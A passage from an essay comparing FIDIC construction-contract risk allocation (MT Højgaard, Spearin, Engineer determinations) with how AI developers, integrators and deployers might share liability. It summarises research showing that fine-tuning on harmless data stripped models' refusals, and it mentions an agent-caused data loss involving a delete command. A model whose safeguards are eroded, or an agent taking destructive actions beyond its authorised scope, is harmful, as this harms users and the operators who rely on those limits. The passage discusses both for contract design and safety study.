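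A sentence deep in the contract's technical requirements also required the design to ensure a lifetime of twenty years. The trial judge held MTH liable. The Court of Appeal reversed because that sentence conflicted with other terms, including the duty to follow J101. In August 2017 the Supreme Court unanimously restored MTH's liability. According to the summary of the UK Supreme Court's *MT Højgaard A/S v E.ON Climate & Renewables UK Robin Rigg East* (2017), a contractor who agrees to meet certain criteria generally takes the risk that the customer's specified design cannot meet them. The technical requirements set only minimum standards, and MTH had to identify where the works needed something stricter. The court accepted that MTH had used proper skill and care and had complied fully with J101, according to Brodies' *Purpose takes precedence in a recent Supreme Court case*.

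The Supreme Court did not decide whether the sentence promised that the foundations would last twenty years or only that the design could objectively be expected to last that long, because MTH was in breach on either reading. Parties who care about the difference need to state in the contract which promise they mean. Bevan Brittan's *Fitness for purpose v compliance with specification* (2017) points to the trouble that follows when one contract contains both kinds of standard.

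FIDIC's 2017 Yellow and Silver Books contain the stronger promise, fitness for purpose, and back it with an indemnity. Under sub-clause 17.4, the contractor must cover the employer's loss from any design error that leaves the works unfit for their intended purpose. In the Red Book, this applies only to the parts the contractor designed. European International Contractors, a trade federation, complains in *FIDIC "Golden Principles"* that FIDIC's early forms required "due care and diligence" and that fitness for purpose has widely replaced it.

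Contracts for power stations and factories often include a more precise promise, with measured performance levels. A contract on the Japanese ENAA form for power plants sets a guaranteed level and a lower minimum. If the plant falls short of the minimum, the contractor must correct it and repeat the tests. If it falls between the two levels, the contractor can either fix it or pay an agreed sum for the shortfall. The employer knows that sum in advance, and nobody has to prove carelessness. A contract limiting an AI product's wrong answers could use the same two levels.

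### When the employer's design is at fault: the Spearin rule

American law protects a contractor who builds to someone else's design. In the US Supreme Court case *United States v. Spearin* (1918), George Spearin agreed to build a dry dock at the Brooklyn Navy Yard for $757,800. A sewer six feet wide crossed the site, and the government's plans specified where and how to rebuild a section of it. Spearin followed the plans exactly, and the government accepted the work.

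About a year later, heavy rain coincided with a high tide. A dam in a connecting sewer, shown on none of the plans, forced most of the water into the rebuilt section, which burst and flooded the excavation. Restoring the sewer would have cost an estimated $3,875. Spearin refused to continue unless the government made the sewers safe or accepted responsibility for future damage. After fifteen months of investigation and correspondence, the government cancelled the contract. The court upheld an award to Spearin of $141,180.86, including $60,000 for lost profit.

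The court held that a contractor bound to build to the owner's plans is not responsible for the consequences of defects in them. When the government prescribed the sewer's dimensions, materials and location, it implicitly warranted that a sewer built that way would be adequate. General clauses requiring the contractor to examine the site, check the plans and take responsibility for the work until completion did not displace that warranty. The duty to check the plans required Spearin to look for discrepancies, not to judge whether the design would work. The warranty applied even though the government had not known about the dam.

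Nearly every state has since endorsed the *Spearin* doctrine, according to the American Society of Civil Engineers' *A new twist* (2021). A federal appeals court quoted the rule again in 2025, as Go Syfert's *United States v. Spearin* records. But under the *Spearin* judgment, a contractor who agrees to do something possible for a fixed price gets no more money if the job proves harder than expected, and ordinarily bears the risk that the soil will sink.

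Spearin and MTH both followed a flawed technical document that the customer had prescribed, but only Spearin escaped the cost. This is partly because Spearin had no say in the sewer's design, whereas MTH did the design itself and had promised a result. The default legal rules also differ. According to Haynes Boone's *Spearin and Thorn*, turnkey contractors are better protected from design risk in the United States than under English law, unless their contracts change the default. A standard form for use in several countries has to state its rule explicitly because the default varies between countries.

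### Changes, damage and defects

Clause 13 lets the Engineer order a variation, which is a change to the works, and the employer pays for it. Under sub-clause 13.3, this can start with an instruction or a request for a proposal. After an instruction, the contractor must describe the work and the methods, and propose changes to the programme, the completion date and the price. The 2017 Red Book adds a default profit of 5% in most cases where the contractor can claim cost plus profit, according to Mondaq's *FIDIC Book Guide Executive Summary*.

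In all three books, sub-clause 4.8 makes the contractor mainly responsible for health and safety on the site, and the 2017 editions expanded this duty. Sub-clause 1.13 requires compliance with the law. The employer is still responsible for certain approvals and for giving access to the land.

Sub-clause 17.1 makes the contractor responsible for the care of the works until completion, when responsibility passes to the employer, according to i-law's *FIDIC Red Book*. If a flood or a fire damages a half-built hospital, the contractor normally has to repair it at its own cost. Sub-clause 17.2 lists the exceptions, including damage from the employer's use of part of the works, from acts or defaults of the employer's staff or its other contractors, from unforeseeable forces of nature, and from exceptional events such as war. Faults in the employer's design are also an exception, but in the Red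 and Yellow Books only if a careful, experienced contractor would not have found them before bidding.

When a contract lists one party's risks as exceptions, the other party carries the rest. An advance version of the 2017 Yellow Book listed all of the employer's risks and gave everything else to the contractor. According to Clyde & Co's *FIDIC Quick Reference Guide Yellow Book 2017*, FIDIC abandoned that approach in the final text after users criticised the draft. For physical damage to the works, though, the contractor still carries every risk not listed as an exception.

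The indemnities in clause 17 determine who ultimately pays when somebody is hurt or property is damaged. The contractor covers the employer for harm arising from the contractor's own activities and people (17.4), and the employer makes a similar promise to the contractor (17.5). If both contributed to the loss, sub-clause 17.6 reduces each indemnity in proportion. A clause like this would give the hospital group, the integrator and the developer a rule for dividing their $5 million, though they would still have to agree on the proportions.

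Offshore oil and gas contracts avoid much of the argument over fault. Under the British LOGIC form, each side pays for injuries to its own people and damage to its own property, even if the other side's negligence caused them. Lawyers call this a knock-for-knock indemnity. It is cheap to apply and easy to insure, but it weakens the incentive to protect the other side's people. Under the LOGIC form, liability for harm to third parties still depends on fault.

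Sub-clause 1.15 caps the contractor's total liability to the employer and excludes most indirect losses for both sides. The parties negotiate the cap, so it can reflect the size of the project. According to Mondaq, the cap and the exclusion both apply to the fitness-for-purpose indemnity in the Red Book, so the indemnity is much less risky for the contractor than it first appears. The cap does not apply in cases of gross negligence.

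The contractor's duties continue after the employer takes over the works. During an agreed Defects Notification Period, the contractor must repair defects that the employer reports. Under Sub-clause 11.2, the contractor also pays for repairs when its faulty manuals, records or training lead staff to operate or maintain the building wrongly. The contractor must complete any training the contract requires, as part of its work, before the employer takes over.

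Some defects stay hidden until after the notification period. Under sub-clause 11.10 of the 2017 Red Book, the contractor's liability for such defects in plant (installed machinery and equipment) ends two years after that period, with some exceptions. The 1999 edition left the matter to national law. National law can also override the contract. In several Gulf states, contractors and designers are liable for major structural defects for ten years, whatever period the contract sets.

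### Subcontracts, and the gaps between them

A contractor under a FIDIC contract is responsible to the employer for its subcontractors' work, so it tries to recover from them whatever it may owe the employer. It uses back-to-back terms, which repeat the duties of the main contract in the subcontract. If the main contract requires a pump that delivers a certain flow, the subcontract requires the same flow from the pump's maker.

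Where the two contracts differ, the firm in the middle can be liable for a loss it cannot recover. In the Robin Rigg dispute, the engineering firm Rambøll had designed the connections that failed. The courts found that Rambøll had not been negligent, since it was reasonable to follow J101 and use the stated value, according to offshoreWIND.biz's *E.ON Wins Robin Rigg Dispute Against MT Højgaard*. A contractor whose designer has promised only reasonable care cannot recover such a loss from the designer, even though it has to pay the employer. The integrator in the hospital example would be in this position if it promised the hospital correct advice and bought its model "as is".

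Copying the main contract word for word into a subcontract does not close every gap. If both contracts allow 28 days to give notice of a claim, a subcontractor who gives notice on the last day may leave the contractor no time to warn the employer, so the subcontract needs a shorter period. A subcontractor whose liability is capped at $2 million will not cover a $20 million loss in full, even if it has taken on the same duties as the contractor. The main contract can also change after the subcontract is signed, and a dispute board's decision under one contract does not bind a firm that signed only the other.

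A firm that passes on a design can also be liable to its subcontractor for that design, even if somebody else drew it. ASCE reports on *Christopher Glass & Aluminum v Tishman Construction*, in which a general contractor dismissed its curtain-wall subcontractor for default but was itself liable to the subcontractor under the Spearin rule.

### What happens when the wrong party carries the risk

Pushing risk down to the contractor can raise the employer's expected cost. Suppose that a site has a one-in-ten chance of hiding rock that would cost $10 million to remove. An employer who keeps the risk pays $1 million on average. If the contractor takes it, a careful bidder adds at least $1 million to the price, plus something for the danger of a loss that could ruin the firm, and the employer pays that amount whether or not there is any rock. A careless bidder adds nothing and may win the job on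 price, but if the rock appears, the contractor will look for other claims to recover the money or go out of business halfway through.

Practitioners agree with this account but offer few measurements to support it. Baker and colleagues write that putting too much risk on the contractor can deter bids, raise prices, prolong construction and increase disputes. Aceris Law says that Silver Book contractors raise their bids to cover unforeseen costs, but neither source gives figures for these effects. An Australian thesis by Young (1993) found that the literature of the time pointed to "risk shifting", in which the party that starts the contract passes risks to the other side whether or not that side can influence them. European International Contractors says that FIDIC's forms have steadily become riskier for its members, who have an obvious interest in the matter.

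Making the contractor carry the ground risk can be worth a higher bid. A public authority with a fixed budget may sensibly pay more to avoid an unexpected cost, much as a household buys insurance. The contractor also has a reason to investigate the site and choose a design that copes with poor soil. These benefits depend on the contractor having enough time and data to investigate and design, a condition FIDIC attaches to the Silver Book. Without that time and data, the employer is mostly paying for the contractor's guess about the ground.

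### How far people follow the contract on site

Changes made before signing can undo a standard form's careful division of risk. FIDIC wrote the Golden Principles because it kept encountering contracts that used its name but no longer kept the balance of risk in its standard forms. FIDIC does not say how common these contracts are. Employers often alter the Engineer's role, for example by requiring the Engineer to get their approval before deciding a contractor's claim.

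People who sign a FIDIC form may not know which one they have. Hernández-García, an arbitrator and FIDIC trainer, often asks colleagues which colour of book their case involves. They usually don't know, and tell him it doesn't matter because "it is FIDIC". This is one lawyer's anecdote, but a tribunal that reads a Yellow Book dispute as if it came under the Red Book could blame the employer for the contractor's design.

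In *The Pitfalls of FIDIC Contracts and How Robust Contract Management Mitigates Them*, McDonough (2026) used contract records and interviews to study three or four Gulf projects worth more than $1 billion each. He found late or poor notices, unclear changes to the scope of work, slow decisions by Engineers, and dispute boards that the parties had never used. He also writes that the site managers who run a contract may not know its requirements as well as the commercial and legal teams who negotiate it. Projects that tracked notices, kept digital records and had a standing dispute board settled claims faster and went to arbitration less often.

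This evidence is thin because McDonough chose projects that already had significant contract problems, so the study cannot show how common such problems are. Well-run projects may also be more likely to keep good records and appoint boards, so these practices may be signs of good management as much as causes of it. Still, the failures he describes are easy to understand on a busy site, where an engineer asks for a change verbally and the crew simply makes it. The 2017 books may make such failures harder to avoid. Mondaq reports that they are 50% longer than their predecessors and require many more notices, and expects the extra administration to burden contractors and add to employers' costs.

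## Which AI risks belong with the developer and which with the deployer?

Bunni's four questions, about control, foresight, ability to bear a loss and ultimate gain, have definite answers only when the risk is narrow. "The assistant gives wrong advice" is too broad, because the fault could lie in the model, the prompt, the hospital's records or the decision to let software advise surgical patients. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that developers generally have more technical expertise and resources than the companies further down the chain, but that does not mean developers should bear every risk. The table gives a proposed starting allocation for seven narrower risks.

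| Risk | Who carries it | Why | Exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capability in the base model | Developer | It chose the training data, can test before release and alone can change the weights | An integrator carries any capability it adds through tools or further training |
| Safeguards bypassed by users | Developer up to an agreed level of resistance, integrator beyond it | The developer can strengthen refusals for every customer; the integrator controls accounts and filters | The deployer answers for its own staff |
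| Safeguards weakened by fine-tuning | Whoever does the fine-tuning | It chose to change the model and can test the result | The developer answers for known effects it kept quiet |
| Faulty integration | Integrator | It writes the prompt and connects the tools and data | The deployer answers for wrong information it supplied |
| Use outside the stated purpose | Deployer | It alone decides which tasks the product does | The supplier answers if it stated the purpose vaguely |
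| Changed model version | Developer | It chooses the date and content of the change | An integrator that had notice and skipped the agreed tests |
| Behaviour nobody foresaw | Developer pays for the repair; the parties share other losses in agreed proportions | Nobody could price it, and the developer is best placed to correct the model | The integrator, if an experienced firm would have foreseen it |

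If the deployer builds its own product, it takes the integrator's risks as well.

The exception for use outside the stated purpose matters because a deployer cannot respect a limit it has not been told about. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) argues that a developer should say clearly whether its model suits a high-risk use, and under what conditions. Developers have a reason to stay vague, since naming a purpose comes close to promising that the model is fit for it. They have less reason if vagueness leaves the risk with them.

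Integration risk needs a finer division for agents, because they act as well as answer. For agents that act for a person on another company's platform, *Delegation Rights* (2026) suggests giving each risk to the party best placed to prevent, monitor or control it. The agent's supplier would be responsible for actions outside the agent's authorised scope and for missing logs, the platform for careless authentication and interface security, and the account holder for knowingly overriding required warnings. Under that division, PocketOS's loss would probably fall first on Cursor, though there would be an argument over how Railway had designed its delete command. The paper presents this as one possible allocation and says its economic model does not produce a unique liability rule.

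### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, usually to make it better at one job. The integrator in the hospital example might fine-tune a general model on past answers to patients. If the model's safeguards then weaken, the developer can say that it supplied a safe model and the integrator can say that it used only harmless examples, and both may be right.

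Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, measured how often models complied with harmful requests before and after fine-tuning on harmless data. Models that had refused almost all of these requests complied with up to 85.7% of them after fine-tuning on just 100 harmless examples. Their accuracy on a set of science questions fell by only about 10%, so an integrator that tested only the model's performance on its intended task could easily miss the change. Screening the examples would not have helped much, because examples picked at random did about as much damage as those picked for how strongly they conflicted with the model's safety training.

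The damage was fairly easy to undo. A few safety examples restored the refusals, and starting each answer with a fixed refusal-style opening halved the rate of compliance with harmful requests without retraining. Guo and colleagues explain this by showing that the model still recognised these requests as harmful, but its last layers no longer turned that recognition into a refusal. A party that fine-tunes a model can therefore reasonably accept a duty to retest and repair it.

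Medical fine-tuning does not reliably make a model safer for medical work. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared medical models with their general counterparts and found no significant overall safety benefit. One medical model, UltraMedical, was consistently safer, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were worse. A hospital should not treat the word "medical" in a product's name as evidence that the product is safer.

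The contract also has to name the safety test and the system that marks the answers. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) found that conclusions about the effect of fine-tuning can depend on both. Automated markers were also unreliable when a fine-tuned model produced incoherent text. Two honest companies could therefore test the same model and disagree about whether it had become less safe.

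The developer keeps some duties when another company modifies its model. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) points out that companies that modify a model may be unable to identify the risks they create if they lack access to the model or information about it. The original developer is unlikely to predict every modification. It can supply its safety tests and describe known problems, and the fine-tuner can run the tests on the finished product. If the fine-tuning takes place on the developer's own servers, the developer could run them too, but it has no such opportunity when others fine-tune published weights on their own machines.

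Lawyers already recommend terms for fine-tuning, though mainly from the developer's side. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm's guide to the EU's AI Act, suggests that developers require prompt reports of modifications, audit rights, documentation, limits on what the customer may change, and an indemnity for fines that the customer's breach causes. (EU law decides separately when the customer becomes the model's provider.) A balanced standard form would keep most of these terms and add duties for the developer:

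> *This fine-tuning clause is only an illustration.* The party that fine-tunes the Model must run the Safety Tests in the Schedule before and after doing so, using the evaluator named there. It must not release the fine-tuned Model if any score is below the agreed minimum. The Developer must supply the Safety Tests and disclose every way it knows that fine-tuning can weaken the Model's safeguards.

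### A new model version as a variation

In construction, the employer usually pays for a variation because the employer ordered it. In AI, the developer normally orders the change, for its own reasons and for all its customers at once. By the same logic, the developer would pay for the disruption.

An average score can hide that disruption. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) ran 900 public test questions 50 times each on three successive OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They counted a question as reliably worse only if the change was statistically significant and the rate of correct answers fell by at least 20 percentage points. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the average score on following instructions rose by 1.9 points, yet results on 8.3% of the questions were reliably worse. All nine of their comparisons contained both reliable gains and reliable losses. When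 they shuffled the version labels 1,000 times, the method found no false changes.

The hospital's questions about blood thinners could be among those that got worse, even with a higher average. The benchmarks cover graduate-level knowledge, mathematics and instruction following, so 8.3% is not an estimate for a hospital. The figure is still a good reason to write a version clause around the customer's own questions.

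Some of the change from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol was in format. The instruction-following score fell by 3.9 points under strict marking but by only 0.04 points when the marking tolerated small formatting differences. Software that expects an answer in one exact form can break even when the answer is right. An integrator can often prevent this cheaply by making its software more tolerant, so the developer should not have to pay for every such failure.

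Customers rarely get enough information to prepare. According to *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), developers publish release notes but seldom disclose what got worse, so customers have to work out the effects afterwards. Advance notice seems to help customers switch in time. *When the Model Retires* (2026) studied open-source applications built on models that were later withdrawn. Four in five genuine moves to another model came after the old one had stopped working, and the share was higher where the developer had given less notice. A company with a hospital contract would probably react faster than these open-source projects.

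> *Illustration only: new model version.* The Developer must give 90 days' notice before replacing a Model version and keep the old version running during that time. Within 45 days, the Integrator must test the new version on the questions in the Schedule. If the new version's accuracy on any question is below the Schedule's minimum, the Integrator may keep the old version for a further 90 days, and the Developer must pay the reasonable cost of adapting the Product. The Developer may make an urgent security change at once but must explain it within two days.

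Filling in the schedule is the hard part. Fifty attempts per question are enough to detect a fall of 20 points, but a hospital would worry about a fall from 99% to 95%, which takes several hundred attempts per question to detect. The developer can also fairly object that keeping old versions running costs money and may leave known security flaws in use, so the illustration sets a time limit.

### Behaviour nobody foresaw

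Under FIDIC's sub-clause 4.12, a contractor that meets unforeseeable ground conditions can claim extra time and cost. An integrator building on a model is in a similar position, because it cannot examine the whole model and the developer holds the best data. The developer would hand over its test results and known failures and be responsible for their accuracy, and the integrator would be responsible for interpreting them. A report of the model's known behaviour, signed by both, could serve the same purpose as the baseline report on ground conditions.

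The comparison fits repair costs better than injuries. Sub-clause 4.12 covers the cost of dealing with the rock, while clause 17 covers harm to people. An employer also owns the finished building, whereas a developer receives only a fee, which is $600,000 a year in the hospital example. It is therefore reasonable to make the developer pay for the correction, but harder to justify making it pay the whole $5 million for something it could not have known.

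A strange behaviour can also appear at many customers at once. After the first report it is no longer unforeseeable, so the date for judging what was foreseeable has to move:

> *Illustration only: unforeseeable behaviour.* If the Model behaves in a way that an experienced integrator who had read the Baseline Report could not reasonably have foreseen, the Developer must correct it or offer a safe alternative, and the Integrator may claim extra time and the cost of changing the Product. The parties share any other loss in the proportions in the Schedule. A behaviour counts as foreseeable from 14 days after the Developer warns the Integrator of it.

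This wording gives the developer a reason to warn quickly, because an integrator that ignores a warning bears the later losses. It also gives the developer a reason to warn about everything, and a long list of vague possibilities would defeat the clause. The contract should therefore accept only warnings that describe a behaviour and the conditions that produce it.

### What a precaution is worth, and to whom

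The cheapest precaution may be one that no single customer would pay for. In an invented example, an integrator has a 2% chance each year of losing $5 million, an expected loss of $100,000 a year. The developer could cut that chance to 0.5% by spending $150,000 a year on extra testing and training. The integrator could halve whatever chance remains by spending $40,000 a year on its own checks.

| Precautions | Chance of loss | Expected loss per integrator | Yearly total with one integrator | Yearly total for each of a hundred integrators |
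|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Integrator's only | 1% | $50,000 | $90,000 | $90,000 |
| Developer's only | 0.5% | $25,000 | $175,000 | $26,500 |
| Both | 0.25% | $12,500 | $202,500 | $54,000 |

With one integrator, the developer's precaution saves $75,000 but costs $150,000, so it isn't worth taking. The integrator's own checks save $50,000 and cost $40,000, a net gain of $10,000. With a hundred such integrators, the developer's precaution still costs $150,000 but saves $7.5 million. Even if every integrator already ran its own checks, replacing them with the developer's precaution would save the integrators $6.5 million in total. Once the developer has acted, each integrator's checks would save only $12,500, less than they cost.

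The hundred integrators would all gain if each paid $1,500, but each would gain more if only the other ninety-nine paid. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes the same problem with checking AI systems. Each deployer pays the full cost of work that produces knowledge and tools useful to everyone, so deployers check too little. A standard form could avoid this by assigning the duty to the developer in every contract and including the cost in the price.

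Liability could also give the developer a reason to act, even if it covered only part of the loss. Suppose the developer had to pay each integrator up to a year's fees, $600,000, when the loss occurred. Cutting the chance of loss by 1.5 percentage points would save the developer an average of $9,000 a year per integrator, so the precaution would pay for itself once it had seventeen integrators. A cap far too low to compensate one hospital can therefore still change how a developer with many customers behaves. It has that effect only if the developer is liable in the first place, and terms that supply the model "as is" mostly prevent that.

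All of this assumes that one precaution works equally well in a hundred different products. This is plausible for a general weakness in the model, but not for a fault in how one hospital's records reach the assistant. The integrator's $40,000 would still be well spent on such faults.

### Tsoy's model of who invests in safety

A developer may also invest in safety without any liability, because customers will pay more for a safer model. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, works out how far this goes in a mathematical model with one developer and several competing firms that build on its model. Each company maximises its profit, and they act in a fixed order:

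1. The developer chooses how much to invest in safety, which Tsoy measures as a number of training examples, *n*.
2. Each firm bargains with the developer over the fee for using the model.
3. Each firm chooses how many safety examples of its own, *k*, to add.
4. The firms decide how much to produce and compete for customers.

Each firm's cost of producing one unit is

*c = a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β*

Here *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model, and the rest is the extra cost of accidents. *b* sets the size of that extra cost, and *β* sets how quickly it falls as training grows. The developer's examples are less relevant to any one firm's work than the firm's own examples, so Tsoy raises *n* to a power *ρ* between 0 and 1. If *ρ* is one half, 10,000 of the developer's examples are worth 100 of the firm's.

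A firm adds examples until the next one costs as much as it saves. Tsoy shows that this happens at a fixed total, *k_m*, which is higher when accidents cost more and lower when examples do. The firm subtracts what the developer has already supplied, so its own investment is

*k\* = max(0, k_m − n^ρ)*

Suppose *k_m* is 100 and *ρ* is one half. If the developer supplies 2,500 examples, worth 50 to the firm, the firm adds work worth another 50. If the developer supplies 10,000, worth 100, the firm adds nothing. As with the hundred integrators, the firm does less work as the developer does more, but the total never falls.

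The developer may still invest too little, because it recovers only part of what its work saves the firms. The fee splits the gain from using the model according to bargaining power. Suppose *ρ* is one half, the firms pay a flat subscription and still do some safety training of their own, and bargaining gives the developer half the gain. By Tsoy's formulas, the developer then supplies a quarter of the examples that would maximise the whole industry's profit. Safety does not suffer in this case because the firms make up the difference, but they duplicate one another's work. When the firms do no safety training of their own, a shortfall by the developer lowers safety.

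Competition, by contrast, generally leads firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because a safer product costs a firm less to run and helps it take sales from rivals. Tsoy also finds that the developer invests more when customers pay a flat subscription than when they pay by the amount of text processed. The firms would together be willing to pay the developer for extra safety, but they negotiate fees separately, and those negotiations do not produce that payment.

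In the main model, the developer is not liable for accidents. An appendix adds this liability and lets the developer and each firm negotiate the fee and the firm's own safety work together. If the law only moves part of the firms' existing liability to the developer, investment and profits stay the same and the fee rises to cover the cost. Adding new liability makes accidents more expensive, which encourages safety work, but it also makes the business less profitable, which discourages it.

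This result seems to contradict the calculation in which capped liability was enough to make the developer act, but the two differ in how the fee is set. In Tsoy's model, the parties negotiate after the developer has invested, so a safer model already earns a higher fee, and liability adds nothing to that reward. With a single published price for all customers, the fee probably depends much less on safety, so liability could matter more. In both cases, customers will probably pay for at least part of the protection they get.

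The economic model leaves out catastrophic harm and covers smaller errors that become less frequent with more training data, so its results do not justify leaving a dangerous capability to the market. It assumes that the firms are alike, that the AI model does not let one firm drive out its rivals, and that regulators enforce their rules perfectly. Its measure of market welfare omits direct harm to consumers, which Tsoy considers separately in an appendix. Tsoy derives the results mathematically and does not test them on real companies.

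### Why a weak duty on the integrator alone can backfire

A contract or law that requires only the integrator to reach a minimum level of safety can make the product less safe, as Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) show in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*. In their model, the developer and the integrator first agree how to split the revenue. The developer then brings the technology to some level of safety, and the integrator raises it further. Revenue grows with the final level of safety, and each party's costs grow with the square of its own contribution.

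In a worked example with no rules, the developer brings safety to 0.25 and the specialist raises it to 0.50. Each earns about 0.19 in profit. A regulator then requires the specialist to reach 0.49, slightly less than it was already achieving. Safety falls to 0.49, the developer's profit rises to about 0.37, and the specialist's falls to zero.

This happens because the developer no longer has to encourage the specialist to do its share. Without a rule, the specialist adds a fixed amount of safety to whatever it receives, so every cut by the developer lowers the final level of safety and the revenue. With the rule, the specialist has to make up the shortfall or leave the market, so the developer can cut its own work to the least that keeps the specialist in business. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak minimum backfires in every version of this simple model in which the two share revenue.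 A minimum cannot backfire if it is set at or above the existing level of safety.

Minimums for both parties work better. With a minimum of 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the specialist, safety doubles to 1 and each earns 0.25, more than without rules. The two companies would like to agree to this themselves, but once the developer has done its part, the specialist gains by doing less than it promised. Laufer and colleagues treat regulation as a way to hold them to the agreement. An enforceable contract could do the same if someone can measure whether each side has done its part.

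In Tsoy's model, a safety minimum for the firms does not backfire as it can in Laufer's. A weak minimum changes nothing and a strict one raises safety, though it can cut profits enough that firms stop using the AI model. Tsoy attributes the difference to the simpler costs in Laufer's model and its lack of competition between firms. The order of events probably matters too, because in Laufer's model the parties fix their shares before the developer invests, so the developer can do less work without losing its share. In Tsoy's, the parties set the fee after the developer invests, and it reflects the developer's work.

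Today's AI contracts look more like Laufer's case in this respect, because the developer usually publishes a price in advance and puts most duties on the customer. Customers can also switch to another developer, though the main version of each model doesn't account for this. Even so, an integrator that accepts a minimum standard should ask the developer to accept one in the same contract.

### Does anyone control what a model does?

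A critic could still object that no party is "best able to control" the risks of an AI model. Engineers build a bridge to a design, whereas a model's behaviour comes from training that its developer does not fully understand. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) points out that the developer can also hardly foresee many of the model's final uses, and Reed and colleagues conclude that no company in the chain has the complete picture.

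The objection is right that no party has complete control, but the risk principle only compares the parties' control, including their control over the consequences. Perhaps nobody could have predicted that a new version would give wrong advice about blood thinners. The developer could still have restored the old version, the integrator could have run a set of surgical questions every night, and the hospital could have sent those questions to a nurse. Each control belongs to a different party, and a contract can require all three.

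*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) offers a way to divide the remaining risks. It treats an AI system as a stack of layers, from the computers it runs on to the records of what it did, and assigns liability for a failed layer to whoever controls it. Being recorded as the owner of the finished system does not by itself make a customer responsible for layers it cannot control. This is a useful answer to contract terms that make customers responsible for updates they could not refuse.

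Dividing risks by layer helps less when a failure appears only where two layers meet. The integrator is then the natural choice to bear the risk, since it joined the parts and can test the assembled product. Some failures will escape that testing, and for these the objection is right that asking who had control gives no answer. Bunni's other questions, about who can bear the loss and who gains from the product, still help. They rarely identify a single company, so the parties have to agree on shares before any of them knows what will fail.

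## Who could certify an AI system as the engineer certifies building work?

A clause on new model versions or unforeseeable behaviour works only if someone can decide whether a version met its minimum score, or whether an experienced integrator would have foreseen a fault. Under FIDIC's Red and Yellow Books, the Engineer decides questions of this kind first, while the work continues.

### The Engineer's two roles

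The employer appoints and pays the Engineer, who acts as the employer's agent for most of the project. Fenwick Elliott's *The Role of the Engineer in the FIDIC 2017 Editions* lists the Engineer's tasks, including measuring and inspecting the works, ordering variations, certifying payments and removing unsafe workers from the site. The Engineer must be a qualified professional engineer and cannot amend the contract or release anyone from a duty under it.

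The second role begins when the parties disagree about a claim. Under sub-clause 3.7 the Engineer stops acting for the employer and must decide "neutrally". The contract does not define the word, but FIDIC's guidance explains it as treating both parties even-handedly, according to Howard Kennedy's *FIDIC 2017 Books*, and the drafters chose the word to avoid old arguments over "independently" and "impartially".

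An employer may require the Engineer to get its consent before using some powers, such as ordering an expensive variation. FIDIC's 2017 books forbid this for determinations, so that the employer doesn't control them. Fenwick Elliott thinks that an employer who deletes this ban arguably breaches FIDIC's Golden Principles.

Contractors still doubt that a person can be neutral towards whoever pays them. BCLP's *FIDIC CONTRACTS* (2026) reports that delegates argued about this at FIDIC's users' conference in London in December 2025. The hard case was an Engineer who had designed part of the works and then had to decide whether a fault in that design called for a variation. Some delegates saw a clear conflict of interest, while others replied that the designer understands the problem best and can fix it fastest. Both points apply to an AI developer's safety team, which knows the model better than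 any outsider and would be judging its own work.

### How a determination works

The 2017 procedure has fixed steps:

1. The Engineer consults the parties, together or separately, and encourages them to agree. They have 42 days, and any agreement must be in writing and signed.
2. If they do not agree, the Engineer has another 42 days to make a fair determination under the contract.
3. If the Engineer misses the deadline, a claim counts as rejected. Any other matter counts as a dispute, which either party can take to the dispute board.
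4. A determination binds both parties at once, unless and until the board or an arbitrator revises it, as Fenwick Elliott's *The 2017 FIDIC dispute resolution procedure* explains.
5. A party that objects must give a notice of dissatisfaction, with reasons, within 28 days. Otherwise the determination becomes final. After the notice, the parties have 42 days to refer the dispute to the board, or the notice lapses.

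Suppose an integrator claims $80,000 for adapting its product to a new model version, and a certifier with the Engineer's powers receives the full claim on 1 March. The parties have until 12 April to agree, and the certifier has until 24 May to decide. If the developer loses, it has to pay even if it objects by 21 June and goes to the board by 2 August.

That pace is tolerable for claims about money, but far too slow when an assistant is giving patients wrong advice. FIDIC has a faster rule for unsafe instructions. If the contractor believes an instruction will reduce the safety of the works, it must say so immediately, before starting the work. The Engineer then has seven days to confirm, reverse or vary the instruction, which is revoked if the Engineer does not reply in that time. An AI contract could treat model updates the same way. An integrator with a specific safety objection would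 stay on the old version until the certifier answered, and the update would lapse for that product if the certifier did not answer in time.

### The taking-over certificate

When the works are nearly ready, the contractor applies for a taking-over certificate under sub-clause 10.1. The Engineer has 28 days to issue it or to refuse and list what the contractor still has to do. Small defects do not prevent taking over unless they substantially affect the use of the building. The certificate gives the date of completion, from which the Defects Notification Period runs. Formal acceptance comes when the Engineer issues a performance certificate after that period ends.

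An AI product could follow the same two stages. The first certificate would list known weaknesses and let the hospital group switch the assistant on for patients. The second would follow several months of real use, which can expose faults that testing missed.

The Silver Book has no Engineer. The employer's side decides claims first, so the contractor relies on the dispute board for protection against a biased decision. AI contracts today also let one side decide, but here the seller decides whether the buyer has broken the acceptable use policy. The contract names no neutral person to review that decision before arbitration or court.

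Large IT contracts usually have no Engineer either. The International Bar Association describes three tiers of joint boards, in which representatives of both sides discuss progress and approve changes. It suggests software may change too often, and need too much discussion, for one engineer to certify. It raises the possibility of a panel of engineers from different disciplines, or a hybrid with joint boards for discussion and one strong decision-maker. The hybrid suits AI better, because joint boards can plan an update well but are bad at deciding which member caused a loss.

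### What a careless certificate costs the certifier

A certificate is worth more if the person who signs it can be sued for signing it carelessly. In *Sutcliffe v. Thackrah and others* (1974), the House of Lords, then England's highest court, settled that architects can be sued for this.

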